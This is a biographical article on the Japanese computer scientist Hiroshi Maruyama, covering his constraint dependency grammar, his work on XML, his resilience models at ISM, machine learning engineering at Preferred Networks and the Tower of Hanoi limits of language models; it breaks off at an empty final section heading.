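# Hiroshi Maruyama: from IBM's Tokyo Research Laboratory to Preferred Networks

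## Education, IBM research and Canon, 1977–2010

Hiroshi Maruyama (丸山宏) is a Japanese computer scientist who spent 26 years at IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo, the last three as its director. After a short time at Canon, he became a professor at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics (ISM), a Japanese national research institute. In 2016 he joined Preferred Networks (PFN), a Tokyo AI company founded in 2014 that makes chips, computing infrastructure, foundation models and industrial applications. He now sits on PFN's board and chairs its audit and supervisory committee, which oversees management. The dates below come from the University of Tokyo's member profile, *Hiroshi Maruyama*, for the years up to 2018, and from Preferred Networks' *Leadership* for the years since.

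| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Researcher, IBM Japan (Japan Science Institute, later the Tokyo Research Laboratory) |
| 1997–2000 | Visiting associate professor, Tokyo Institute of Technology, alongside IBM |
| 2003–2004 | Secondment to IBM Business Consulting Services |
| 2006–2009 | Director, Tokyo Research Laboratory, and corporate officer |
| 2009–2010 | Deputy head, Digital Platform Development Headquarters, Canon |
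| 2011–2016 | Professor, ISM |
| 2016–2018 | Chief strategy officer, PFN |
| From April 2018 | PFN Fellow |
| 2020–2024 | Executive Fellow, Kao Corporation, on secondment from PFN |
| From September 2025 | Director and chair of the audit and supervisory committee, PFN |

Maruyama's early and late work use two different ways of making a program. In his lecture slides *コンピュータサイエンスの役割* ("The Role of Computer Science"), he explains them with the conversion of Celsius to Fahrenheit. A programmer who knows the relation writes F = 1.8 × C + 32. In machine learning, the developer instead collects pairs of readings (0 and 32, 100 and 212), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose function until its outputs match the pairs. Fitting a straight line requires finding two numbers, but a model that recognizes pictures may have tens of millions. Even a small color image of 100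 by 100 pixels enters the function as 30,000 values.

The method is useful because it works when nobody knows the rule. However, its outputs are trustworthy only for inputs close to the examples, and nobody can guarantee that they are always right. Maruyama later called this way of working inductive development.

In a 2025 lecture, *人工知能研究の今までとこれから* ("AI Research So Far and From Here On"), Maruyama divides the history of AI into two periods. In the first, which lasted about fifty years, researchers gave machines explicit knowledge and a search procedure. This worked well for puzzles, games and algebra, where people know the rules exactly. For recognizing images and using language, which children do without effort, it was in his words no good at all. Maruyama had used rules himself when he worked on language for much of his first decade at IBM.

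### Tokyo Institute of Technology

Maruyama wrote his first program in 1975, on a high-school minicomputer. In 1977 he entered the Department of Information Science at Tokyo Institute of Technology, when few Japanese universities taught the subject as a specialty. The first processor he studied, on paper, was the Intel 8080.

Maruyama remembers the curriculum as mostly mathematics: Turing machines, automata and formal languages, set theory and topology, information theory, numerical analysis, probability and statistics, along with compilers and computer architecture. (The slide's heading dates these courses to 1974–1977, which must be a mistake, since he was still at high school in 1975.) He does not think there were any classes in software engineering, operating systems, networks, security or artificial intelligence, though he later worked on security and AI at IBM. His master's research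 was in AI, on systems that understand natural language, under the computer scientist Akinori Yonezawa.

He finished the degree in 1983 and joined IBM Japan the same year. He received his doctorate in engineering in 1995, according to a profile at the end of his essay *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What We Should Do as AI Researchers"). A publisher's biography, InformIT's *Hiroshi Maruyama*, says the doctorate was from Kyoto University. By 1995 he had already published the work that other language researchers took up.

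### Constraint dependency grammar

That work concerns sentences with too many possible structures. In "Put the block on the floor on the table in the room," each of the three prepositional phrases can attach to the verb or to an earlier noun, allowing 14 structures. A fourth such phrase would raise the count to 42 and a fifth to 132, so a program that lists every structure before choosing one will soon become too slow.

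*Structural Disambiguation with Constraint Propagation*, Maruyama's paper for the 1990 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, proposed resolving a sentence's ambiguity without writing out its possible parse trees. Its formalism, constraint dependency grammar, describes a sentence by links, each running from a word to the word it modifies. Every word has one or more roles, and each role takes a pair of values ⟨a, d⟩, where a is a label from a finite list (subject, object and so on) and d is the position of the word it modifies, or "nil" if it modifies nothing. A grammar consists of a set of words, a set of roles, a set of labels and a constraint that every acceptable assignment of values must satisfy. Maruyama mostly limited the constraint to conditions on one link or on two links together, so that checking it takes less computation.

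The paper's smallest example has four rules. A determiner must link to a noun on its right. A noun must link to a verb on its right, as that verb's subject. A verb links to nothing, and no two words may link to the same word with the same label. "A dog runs" satisfies all four rules. "A runs" fails because the determiner has no noun to link to, and "Dog dog runs" fails because both nouns would have to be the subject of the same verb.

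For the sentence about the block, Maruyama treats "put", "the block" and the three prepositional phrases as five units. The core grammar contains only syntactic rules. A prepositional phrase links leftward, either to the verb (as a location) or to a noun or another prepositional phrase (as a description), and links may not cross. "On the floor" can therefore link to two units, "on the table" to three and "in the room" to four. That makes 24 combinations, and the ban on crossing reduces them to the 14.

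The program stores these implicitly, in a constraint network. It keeps a list of candidates for each unit and a grid of ones and zeros for each pair of units, with a zero wherever two candidates are incompatible. For example, if "on the floor" goes with "put", "on the table" cannot go with "the block" because the links would cross, so that cell gets a zero.

Now the program can use knowledge about the world. Suppose someone adds that a floor is not on a table, and that a verb takes at most one location. The first fact rules out "the floor" as a candidate for "on the table", and the second puts more zeros in the grids. The program then propagates these changes. If "on the floor" goes with "put", then "on the table" can't also go with "put", because the verb would have two locations, and it can't go with "the block", because the links would cross. "On the table" has no other candidates left,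 so the row for linking "on the floor" to "put" holds only zeros, and the program deletes that candidate. A deletion in one list can empty a row in another, so the program repeats the check until nothing changes, which leaves four readings.

The fact that no object can be on two distinct objects resolves the remaining ambiguity. The block is already on the floor, so "on the table" must specify where to put it, and "in the room" can then only describe the table.

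| Phrase | Candidates under syntax alone | After the facts about floors and locations | After the fact about objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the floor | put, block, | block | block |
| on the table | put, block, floor | put, block | put |
| in the room | put, block, floor, table | put, block, table | table |
| Readings left | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Maruyama borrowed the deletion procedure from earlier work on constraints, including David Waltz's on interpreting line drawings of scenes with shadows. He added a grammar in which the procedure could run and an analysis of how much computation it takes. With n words, k roles per word and l labels, the network has nk roles, and each can take about nl values. There are at most (nk)² grids, each with (nl)² cells. Since k and l are fixed for a given grammar, the work of building the network and the work of filtering it both grow as n⁴. This growth is steep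 but polynomial, unlike the growth in the number of readings.

The formalism also covers more languages than context-free grammars, which were the usual tool. Constructions with "respectively" ("A, B and C do D, E and F, respectively") resemble a string followed by an exact copy of itself. No context-free grammar can generate the set of all such doubled strings, but a constraint grammar can, by making each word link to its partner in the other half. Maruyama also reports a proof that two roles per word are enough to generate any context-free language. *Constraint Dependency Grammar and its Weak Generative Capacity* (Maruyama, 1990), published in a Japanese software journal, is devoted to the formalism's generative power.

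The weak point is easy to see in the example. Syntax alone left 14 readings, and filtering could not remove a single one until someone supplied the facts about floors, tables and blocks. The paper simply assumes that each word already carries the features those facts need. It has no test on a body of real text and no estimate of how many such facts a newspaper would require. (Probably a great many.)

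In practice, Maruyama's solution was to ask the user. IBM's researchers used the grammar in a system that translated Japanese newspaper text into English, and Maruyama (1990) described its parser in a second paper, *An Interactive Japanese Parser for Machine Translation*. The system first cut the text into words and phrases, and the user seldom had to intervene at this step. The hardest step was deciding which phrase modified which, and the user normally had to help with it. The constraint network suited this arrangement because the program could treat the user's answers as additional constraints and propagate their consequences.

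At Purdue University, Harper and Helzerman (1993) extended the grammar in *PARSEC* to spoken language and to words with more than one possible grammatical category. Maruyama, meanwhile, was moving somewhat toward data-based methods. The ACL Anthology lists a 1992 paper under the name *Hiroshi Maruyama*, written with Hideo Watanabe, on example-based translation, which reuses stored translations where older systems applied rules. It also lists a 1993 paper on a "mega-word" corpus with grammatical tags. Neither title mentions machine learning in the later sense, but compiling a million tagged words suggests that the researchers had at least begun to doubt that they could write everything down as rules.

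### XML, web services and security

In the second half of the 1990s Maruyama turned to XML, a text format designed to be unambiguous. It labels each piece of data so that programs from different makers can exchange documents and interpret their parts the same way. An XML processor is a parser, like the one for Japanese, but it must follow a published standard exactly and reject any document that breaks it. The standard comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. According to the author biography at ValoreBooks, Maruyama's team at IBM built one of the first processors to comply with it fully.

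Maruyama led the team, but InformIT's author page *Yuichi Nakamura* credits Kent Tamura with creating the IBM XML Parser for Java, which later became the open-source Xerces. The team's book, *XML and Java: Developing Web Applications*, appeared in 2002 with Maruyama as lead author. His co-authors included Naohiko Uramoto, a member of a consortium working group; Makoto Murata, a member of the original group behind XML 1.0; and Yuichi Nakamura, who contributed to open-source software for XML messaging.

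The University of Tokyo also lists standardization among Maruyama's own activities, along with research and development. But the committee seats mentioned in the book biographies belonged to colleagues, and his role looks more like that of technical lead and architect. InformIT describes him similarly, as a Senior Technical Staff Member designing technology for web services and security. Web services are programs that call one another over the internet, often across company boundaries and in this period usually through XML messages. They need security because a company that receives an order as a message needs proof of who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way.

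From 1997 to 2000, Maruyama was also a visiting associate professor at Tokyo Institute of Technology. In 2003, while IBM was shifting its business from manufacturing toward services, it seconded him to its consulting arm for a year. By then he had also researched logic programming, handwriting recognition and multimedia at IBM.

### Directing the laboratory, and Canon

Maruyama became director of the Tokyo Research Laboratory and a corporate officer in 2006. He set out his thinking about the job in a book, 企業の研究者をめざす皆さんへ ("To Everyone Who Aims to Be a Corporate Researcher"), whose title also carries the English phrase "Research That Matters". A later edition adds 新 ("new") to the start of the Japanese title.

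According to a reader's notes on the book, Scrapbox's *To those who aim to become a researcher in a company*, its main positions are that research matters when it affects the world, that a company does research because it needs the result and a researcher's interest in the question is not reason enough, and that managers should not evaluate researchers by numerical criteria.

These positions conflict a little. A director who wants effects on the world will be somewhat tempted to count them as patents, papers or revenue, and a laboratory that refuses to count has to rely on the judgment of people who understand the work. That can also go wrong, since a researcher has less to appeal to when the director's judgment is bad. Much of the book covers the skills that such an arrangement requires. One part covers communication, including communication across cultures, and another covers researchers'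 careers. The fuller chapter list in nishio's *To those who aim to become a researcher in a company* also includes a part on leadership and strategy for running the organization.

Maruyama's distrust of scoring fits a broader view he expressed later. In a slide marked as personal opinion, he asks why so many Japanese companies are struggling and points to the quality-management standards, security-management standards and corporate governance that arrived in turn from the late 1980s. He contrasts strict processes, comprehensive documents and detailed plans with conversation, working products and trust, and traces the latter habits to the small, self-organized quality circles of Japanese factories. He made the slides well over a decade after leaving the laboratory, so they are better evidence of what he learned from management than of how he managed.

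In 2009 Maruyama left IBM to become deputy head of Canon's Digital Platform Development Headquarters, and he stayed at Canon until 2010. He tends to leave Canon out when he introduces himself to an audience. His slides go straight from IBM to ISM in 2011, and a note in the margin puts the IBM years under "so-called computer science" and everything after them under statistics, data science and machine learning.

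## The Institute of Statistical Mathematics, 2011–2016

Maruyama moved to ISM in April 2011, three weeks after the earthquake and tsunami in northeastern Japan, and headed its Service Science Research Center until March 2016. He looked back on those five years in a 2018 paper, *アジャイルな社会に向けて* ("Towards Agile Society"). He writes that the center's projects had little obvious connection, but that in hindsight they were all about how to face change.

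Sources differ on when the center began. The retrospective dates its start to 2011, just after the earthquake, but the institute's handbook (統計数理研究所, *2012-2013 要覧*, 2012) gives January 2012 and traces the center to a group that studied the quality and reliability of products and services. In a preface, Maruyama and Junji Nakano, who succeeded him as head, give the center's dates as fiscal years 2012 to 2016. Most likely Maruyama began the work on arrival and the institute made it a formal center the following January.

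He was also a vice director of the institute for part of this time. His Preferred Networks biography dates this title to 2011, though that may be when he joined the institute. The handbook lists him in the post on April 1, 2012, responsible for the budget and public relations. By April 1, 2015, the institute listed three other people as vice directors, and Maruyama was still running the center.

### Data for decisions

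IBM had proposed service science while it was shifting toward services, a change Maruyama saw from inside the company. In the center's 2012 brochure, he complained that people who run services had no equivalent of the mechanical or chemical engineering that manufacturers can draw on, and made most decisions by intuition and experience. Services are also hard to study because their value depends heavily on circumstances. Providers can't stock them in advance, and two customers may value the same service quite differently.

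The center concentrated on decisions based on data because the whole field was too broad for it. Maruyama divides data analysis into three kinds and explains them with a well-known story about beer and nappies (diapers). Suppose that on one day 400 supermarket customers buy beer, 350 buy nappies and 300 buy both.

Descriptive analysis shows the shop what happened. Data mining software can find the pairing in the till records even if nobody suspected it, but it will also find that people buy bread with milk. A person has to decide which pairing is interesting and think of a reason for it, perhaps that young fathers do the shopping. This is hard to automate because nobody can define "interesting" in advance.

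Predictive analysis estimates how many beer buyers will also buy nappies on another day, when there are 250 beer buyers, or 1,000, or when they are all men in their thirties. Three quarters of the first day's beer buyers also bought nappies, which would suggest about 188 out of 250, but that ratio reflects only one day's mix of customers. A statistical model relates nappy purchases to the number and type of beer buyers, and it can also fill in figures that a broken till failed to record.

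Prescriptive analysis helps the shop choose what to do. An analyst can run a handful of options through the predictive model and compare the results, or use an optimization program to search for the best option when there are very many. The shop can also try options out, as websites do when they show each visitor one of two versions of an advertisement at random and count the clicks.

Maruyama suggests that a model could show whether a promotion that raises beer sales by 20% would also sell more nappies. That seems optimistic, because a model fitted to ordinary days covers only the people who buy beer at the ordinary price, and a discount might bring in students with no children. Running a trial promotion would settle the question. Someone must also define the best decision, since clicks, sales, profit and customer satisfaction can favour different choices, and Maruyama warns that an optimum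 may not be what the decision-maker wanted.

When the center worked with companies, its researchers asked, "What would you need to know in order to decide?" Maruyama found that this question always helped in choosing a method. In one of his examples, a company's stock for Latin America is running out fast. The market may be growing, the company's distribution may be failing, or shops may be temporarily over-ordering to protect their own supplies. The company needs to know the cause first, because a forecast that extends recent orders could lead it to expand a factory for demand that doesn't exist. Maruyama reports no outcomes from the partner companies, so the evidence that the question is useful is his own experience.

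KAKEN's *MARUYAMA Hiroshi 丸山 宏*, an entry in Japan's database of research grants, lists Maruyama as a team member on a 2012–2014 project on mining shopping-basket data, led by Masayuki Numao at the University of Electro-Communications.

### What makes a system resilient

After the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Japan often used the word 想定外, meaning "beyond what anyone had assumed". In a 2012 paper, Maruyama and five colleagues asked how a society could prepare for such events. Their project, Systems Resilience, ran from fiscal 2012 to 2015. They defined resilience as resistance plus recovery, meaning that a system keeps working through a disturbance or regains its function afterward. Engineers could perhaps build a seawall high enough for the 2011 tsunami, but the cost would be unrealistic, so at some point it makes more sense to spend on recovery.

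One part of the project looked for that point. Another studied living things, such as the bacterium *E. coli*, which can still multiply after losing any one of about 4,000 of its 4,300 genes. A third worked on computational models. The fourth dealt with social rules and favored "co-regulation", in which companies regulate themselves first and the government covers the risks and gaps. *Towards Systems Resilience* (Maruyama and Minami, 2013) describes the common aim as finding what separates resilient systems from the rest.

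The researchers first needed a way to compare cases from such different fields. Maruyama sorts them along three axes.

| Axis | Distinctions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Deliberate or not; frequent or rare; predictable or not; brief or long; external or internal | War and natural disaster; a typhoon's path and a large earthquake |
| System | Its field; one individual or a whole population; self-repairing or dependent on people; one clear goal or many | An ecosystem and an organization; a company and a community |
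| Recovery | Same structure (engineering); same function in a new structure (functional); new function and purpose (adaptive) | A replaced part; IBM's move into services; Japan before and after the war |

The classification matters because no strategy works everywhere. On a 2014 poster, Maruyama pairs frequent events such as traffic accidents with prevention, and very rare ones such as giant meteorites with recovery. The poster has a fourth heading for the phase of a crisis, which the 2018 version turns into a separate cycle of design, operation, early warning, emergency, recovery and innovation. For example, spare capacity belongs to the design phase, while in an emergency the authorities might relax privacy rules so that rescuers can find people.

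### The SR model

The project's mathematical model, the SR model, starts from a simple case. Maruyama describes a system's state by n bits, which gives 2ⁿ possible states. An environment C is the set of states acceptable in it, so a system in state s fits its environment if s is in C. If the environment changes to C′ and s is not in C′, the system must change one bit at a time until its state is in C′. A system that can always do this within k steps is k-resilient.

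A shop, for example, can be described by three bits that record whether its premises are open, whether it accepts online orders and whether it delivers. In normal times the premises must be open, so C = {100, 101, 110, 111}. If a flood keeps customers away, the shop must take online orders and deliver, with the premises open or shut, so C′ = {011, 111}. If an earthquake damages the building and cuts the internet connection, the premises must shut and online orders must stop, so C′ = {000, 001}.

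| Starting state | Steps after the flood | Steps after the earthquake | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100: open only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 110: open, online orders | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 101: open, delivers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111: all three | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The shop that does everything is ready for the flood but needs two changes after the earthquake. The shop that delivers without taking online orders needs at most one change after either disaster. This result depends on the list of environments, since the second shop would need three changes if a third disaster left 010 as the only acceptable state. The definition also counts every change equally, whether it means hiring a driver or rebuilding the premises.

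*Systems Resilience*, a 2013 paper by Schwind, Okimoto and colleagues with Maruyama as last author, replaced the yes-or-no test with costs and set four conditions for resilience. The cost must never exceed a ceiling (resistance), and the total cost of each spell above a safe level must stay within a fixed limit (recoverability). The average cost must stay low (functionality), and no single change of state may cost too much (stabilizability). A resilient system has to meet all four under the same strategy, because a strategy that satisfies one condition may violate another.

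Their example is a country of three islands, where low spending on an island costs 0, medium 1 and high 3. If the safe level is 3 and the recovery budget is 6, a disaster on two islands raises the total to 7, which is 4 above the safe level. The total falls to 5 when one island recovers, which is 2 above the safe level, and to 3 when the other recovers. The excess adds up to 6, exactly what the budget allows. If a new disaster strikes the third island just as the second one recovers, the country spends another round at 5, and the total excess of 8 breaks the condition.

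Researchers had already measured resilience after a disaster by adding up the lost performance over time. Maruyama wanted a measure that could be used beforehand. The model provides one by listing every possible future, calculating the loss in each and taking the worst. The need to list every future fits poorly with a project about events that nobody had foreseen.

### Can a system be resilient forever?

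Maruyama also concludes that nobody can guarantee resilience forever. Suppose that in each round a disturbance adds 1 to the system's cost with probability 1/2, and a repair then takes 1 off with probability 1/2. Over a round, the cost rises by 1 with probability 1/4, falls by 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays the same. This is a random walk, and its possible values form a bell curve around the starting point that keeps getting wider, with a standard deviation of √(t/2) after t rounds. For any ceiling, there is some chance that the cost will eventually pass it. The chance of reaching 10 above the start is about 16% within 100 rounds and about 89% within 10,000. Maruyama therefore asks people who discuss resilience to specify whether they mean the next 10, 100 or 1,000 years.

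The bell curve stays centered on the starting point only because disturbance and repair are equally strong. If a disturbance instead succeeds with probability 0.4 and a repair with probability 0.6, the cost rises in 16% of rounds and falls in 36%. If the cost can fall without limit, the chance that it ever reaches 10 above the start is (0.16/0.36)¹⁰, or about 0.03%. But a limitless fall is hardly realistic, because it would let a lucky system build up unlimited protection against future disasters.

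If the cost can't go below zero, the system keeps returning to zero and getting new chances to fail, so it is certain to reach 10 eventually. Starting from zero, this takes about 30,000 rounds on average, compared with 220 with equal odds. For a ceiling of 20, the averages are about 100 million and 840.

Maruyama's conclusion therefore doesn't need equal strength. It only needs disturbances to outrun repairs now and then, and in this model only a repair that never fails would rule that out. The odds matter a great deal for how long the system lasts, however, and a modest advantage in repair can postpone failure almost indefinitely. (Real disasters are less kind, since they don't arrive one unit at a time.)

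Maruyama admits two limits to the model. The cost function is fixed, so the model doesn't handle a system that comes out of a disaster with new values, as postwar Japan did. It also assumes a closed world, so it can't represent a change in the system's boundary, such as when a parent company absorbs a failing subsidiary and saves the jobs. Schwind and colleagues did let variables and costs change over time, but only in ways the modeler specifies beforehand.

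In *Systems Resilience*, their report on a workshop for mathematical and social researchers, Maruyama, Müller and Furuta (2015) wrote more bluntly that the results of mathematical work on resilience rarely reach real-world problems.

Perhaps for this reason, Maruyama ends the retrospective's chapter on resilience by arguing that a society in crisis has to establish what happened, agree on what to restore first, and keep talking about what it values. He borrows from a book on influenza by Hideaki Sena and Yasuo Suzuki. People have to agree on priorities before the mathematics can begin, because that agreement sets the cost function.

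### Training data scientists

The center's work with businesses raised the question of who would do the analysis. From fiscal 2013 to 2015, the center ran a program for the education ministry to build a network for training data scientists.

Data scientists ranged from apprentices to leaders of the profession, came from fields as different as physics and management, and worked as consultants, in-house specialists or freelancers, so no single course would suit them all. They also needed practical experience, because the job requires software engineering and business sense as well as statistics, and people learn much of the software engineering and business sense at work. The program arranged internships and a data analysis hackathon. Feedback from the internships supported the need for practical experience, though Maruyama gives no comparison with people trained in other ways.

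The last finding was that training data scientists does little good if their employers can't judge what the analysis means. Maruyama concluded that society as a whole needed to understand data better.

He credits the program with some success because members of its network contributed, directly or indirectly, to many later developments. For instance, Shiga University opened Japan's first data science faculty in 2017, and a professional association had more than 50 corporate members by January 2018. Interest in big data was growing quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the program.

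### Science, democracy and cognitive bias

Maruyama's view of what ordinary citizens need to understand goes well beyond statistics. He argues that people have to reach agreement in order to live together, and that they have developed two especially good ways of doing it: science for settling what is true, and democracy for settling what to do. He thinks information technology is now undermining the assumptions on which both rest.

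In science, the trouble comes from testing too many hypotheses. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That was a reasonable safeguard when each test took effort. Now a researcher can test 20 unrelated hypotheses with a few clicks. Even if all are false, one will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Maruyama cites a report in *The Economist* that only 11% of "landmark" cancer studies held up when other researchers repeated them, and thinks multiple testing is part of the reason.

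Democracy rests on the assumption that citizens can inform themselves, discuss a question and judge it by their own reasoning. The internet seemed likely to help, but people often rely on quick intuition, which has predictable biases that can be exploited through data analysis. On social media, people who agree find one another so easily that they come to think everyone agrees. Advertisers have long used such biases, and recommendation systems now do so with machine learning. Maruyama writes that this would be tolerable if it affected only shopping, but some people are trying to use the same methods in politics, which he calls a new threat to the ideas of the Enlightenment.

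In 2018 he took this far more seriously than the humanlike AI described in press reports, which he considered still a long way off. He gives no measurement of how much such techniques change votes, so he relies on known biases and commercial practices, and on the warnings of writers such as Al Gore and the philosopher Joseph Heath.

His remedies are all for the individual. He thinks citizens should learn why institutions such as democracy arose, what information technology can and can't do, and where their own judgment is weak. He recognizes that a bias is by definition something you don't notice, and he passes on Heath's advice to take at least a little time over important decisions. That is sensible, but it leaves each citizen alone against companies that can test thousands of messages a day. The retrospective doesn't apply co-regulation to the problem, though the resilience project had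 studied it for privacy and cybersecurity. Maruyama turned to the duties of AI researchers only in a later essay.

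## Machine learning engineering at Preferred Networks and Kao, 2016–2024

Maruyama moved from ISM to PFN in April 2016 as chief strategy officer. At ISM, statistical models had helped managers make decisions, but PFN built them into products, where they might steer a car or guide a robot's arm. PFN therefore had to specify, test and maintain them like any other software.

Much of his public work in the post was explaining where the technology was going. On April 28, 2016, in his first month, he gave a talk, *IoTと分散機械学習* ("IoT and Distributed Machine Learning"), to a committee of Japan's economy ministry. He conjectured that much of the value of data would move to the "edge", the cars, machines and sensors that produce it. Sensors were producing more data, but each bit was worth less and nobody would use most of it, so processing all of it in case it proved useful might not be worth the cost.

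In April 2018 Preferred Networks (PFN) reorganized to give younger staff more room to grow with support from experienced colleagues. It named seven corporate officers and created the position of PFN Fellow for an employee whose long research record is respected inside and outside the company. Maruyama was the only Fellow, and after the reorganization he was neither a director nor a corporate officer.

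### Programs learned from examples

Shortly before the change, Maruyama set out his view of software in *Impact of Deep Learning on our Society* (2018), using a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter as his example. In what he calls deductive development, the developer codes the formula F = 1.8C + 32 directly. In the inductive version, as his retrospective describes it, the developer buys a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer and reads both from time to time to collect examples.

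Suppose the developer takes four slightly inaccurate readings: 0°C and 33°F, 10°C and 49°F, 20°C and 68°F, and 30°C and 87°F. The straight line that fits them best is F = 1.81C + 32.1. This line is a usable converter, though it gives 213.1°F for boiling water where the formula gives 212°F.

The readings are now the specification, so a faulty thermometer makes a faulty specification. If the Fahrenheit thermometer reads two degrees high, the converter's output will also be two degrees high, and it will still pass any test that uses readings from the same thermometer.

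Machine learning also complicates testing. Programmers normally do regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change to check that they haven't broken anything. If the developer adds a fifth reading, 40°C and 103°F, the best line becomes F = 1.78C + 32.4. At 30°C the error shrinks from 0.4°F to 0.2°F, but at 0°C it grows from 0.1°F to 0.4°F. Retraining can slightly change almost every output, so someone has to decide how much lost accuracy on some inputs is acceptable for a gain on others. The 2018 slides list regression testing among the open problems.

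Maruyama liked the method because it made rework inexpensive. Software developers had copied manufacturers' practice of fixing every requirement in advance because changing one later was so expensive. With a trained program, they can add examples of the new requirement and retrain it. Maruyama notes that this is inexpensive only if the new examples are, and that his estimate leaves out the cost of computing.

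The slides estimate that finishing training within a day takes about one teraflops (a trillion calculations a second) for each gigabyte of data. Ten test cars that each record a terabyte a day for 100 days produce a million gigabytes, so retraining on all of it in a day would take a million teraflops.

The developer must also choose what kind of function to fit. A straight line works here because the true relation is straight. The slides also show a small neural network with two layers of ten nodes. It has 141 adjustable numbers: 20 for the first layer, 110 for the second and 11 for the output. Such a network can fit many shapes, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right one. In practice, deep networks fit noise less often than their size would suggest.

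Maruyama calls deep learning "pseudo Turing complete", meaning roughly that it can stand in for any program. He cites a 1989 theorem by George Cybenko, but the theorem is narrower than his claim. It covers only continuous functions over a bounded range of inputs, and it guarantees that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it.

By 2021, in slides for an ISM event, Maruyama was instead contrasting programs that people make with programs that they search for. Many programmers already write tests first and then the least code that passes them, so their tests serve as an approximate specification. Training takes this further by having a computer search a family of functions for one with a small error on the examples. The family could be straight lines, neural networks or even all C programs. On this account the two kinds of development differ less than the Celsius example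 suggests, since a conventional program that has passed its tests may also be wrong on the next input.

### The machine learning engineering group

Maruyama wanted a discipline for this work, which he named machine learning engineering after software engineering. He argued for it in a 2017 paper with Kido. In January 2018 he ran a workshop session on it at Miyajima with Fuyuki Ishikawa, Takeo Imai and Nobukazu Yoshioka. They wrote in their abstract that conventional software engineering had been almost useless for machine learning and that developers were relying on trial and error.

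In their introduction to a 2019 special issue, Maruyama and Takahide Nogayama of IBM Japan compared the problems of machine learning engineering to the "software crisis" of about fifty years earlier, when projects ran over budget, never finished or produced poor programs. They argued that engineers had overcome that crisis and could overcome this one. Among the new problems, they noted that accuracy can fall after delivery because the incoming data no longer resemble the training data, and that a system can hand difficult cases to a person only if it first detects that it has made a mistake.

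The special interest group on Machine Learning Systems Engineering (MLSE) began work within the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology in 2018. In his 2022 keynote at the Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference, *Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, Maruyama dated the community to 2017, so it probably started informally and joined the society the following year. He reviewed what it had and hadn't achieved in five years. MLSE also had a part in a 2019 statement on fairness.

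Ishikawa, a researcher at the National Institute of Informatics, deserves most of the credit for organizing the group. NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018) credits him with a central role in launching it. Maruyama argued early for the discipline, helped start the discussion about it and explained it to a wider audience.

Ishikawa's concerns were also more commercial. A developer and client can normally agree on what a system will do and what it will cost, but nobody knows how accurate a trained system will be until it has been built. Many projects began with a trial version, but a system that worked on trial data could still perform poorly on real data. He wanted to keep hand-written rules for the most critical parts and use training for the rest. In his slides, Maruyama handles the same uncertainty with a series of checkpoints, at which the developer and client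 review the data, the model's accuracy and the business goal before continuing.

In 2018 Maruyama also forecast, in "Maruyama's Conjecture", that by 2020 more than half of new software would contain components that developers had trained or had tuned by black-box optimization, which means trying many settings and keeping the ones that score best. The date was probably far too early. In September 2018 Ishikawa was still describing companies that struggled to turn a trial into a product, and much new software, such as websites, forms and accounting systems, needs no trained components.

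The forecast is hard to score exactly because the result depends on what counts as a component. A shop's website that calls an outside recommendation service might count as having one. The code that language models now write doesn't necessarily support his forecast, since a program written by a trained model need not contain one.

### Three limits, and the Tower of Hanoi

In his 2025 lecture, Maruyama gives three limits of statistical models, almost unchanged from the 2018 slides:

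- **The future may differ from the past.** A model learns from old data, so its predictions fail when the world changes. The Celsius converter is safe because the relation between the scales is fixed, but a model of what people buy isn't.
- **Rare cases are missing from the data.** Beyond its examples, a model is guessing. The fitted line did well at 100°C only because the developer had chosen a straight line. Four readings between 0 and 30 would do little to keep the 141-number network straight that far out.
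- **Nothing is certain.** The training data are a sample, and a sample always differs somewhat from what it represents.

These are limits on what examples alone can guarantee. A developer can get around some of them by adding knowledge, as with the straight line, or by having another program check the output. The lecture's example of failure, the Tower of Hanoi, shows how much this matters.

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of n disks. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Maruyama reports on his slide that even reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, fail at ten disks, while an ordinary program instantly solves the puzzle for up to about 20. He concludes that people shouldn't use language models for problems that algorithms handle well.

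His source is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. The models they tested began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40. The models still had room to write more, but according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they wrote much less once the puzzle became too large for them.

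*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared the same month, asked models including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In what it calls preliminary testing, the models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Writing out the solution would have meant listing 32,767 moves.

The models therefore knew how to solve the puzzle, and their trouble was in carrying out a long solution without a slip. If a model gets 99.9% of its moves right and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time and the 15-disk puzzle practically never. For an even chance at 20 disks, it could afford only about one error in 1.5 million moves. (Real error rates needn't stay constant, but the length of the task does most of the damage.)

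*LEAD* (2026), a study of long tasks, gives the model the best strategy for the puzzle in the prompt, forbids outside tools and asks for every move. This tests whether the model can carry out a long task more than whether it understands the puzzle. The study separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording the result, and one of its methods gives the model only the current position and asks for a single move.

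Tools can also help with the second limit. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models to use external tools, then tested them on problems larger than those in training. One task involved following a chain of calculations through a graph, and models with a search tool handled graphs of 1,000 nodes.

Maruyama's third limit still holds, and so does his practical advice, as long as the language model is allowed to write the algorithm. The model then has to get the algorithm right only once, and the program carries out the 32,767 moves exactly. The example doesn't show that language models can't solve the puzzle, and a model that can write and run code avoids the difficulty.

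### Kao and the virtual human model

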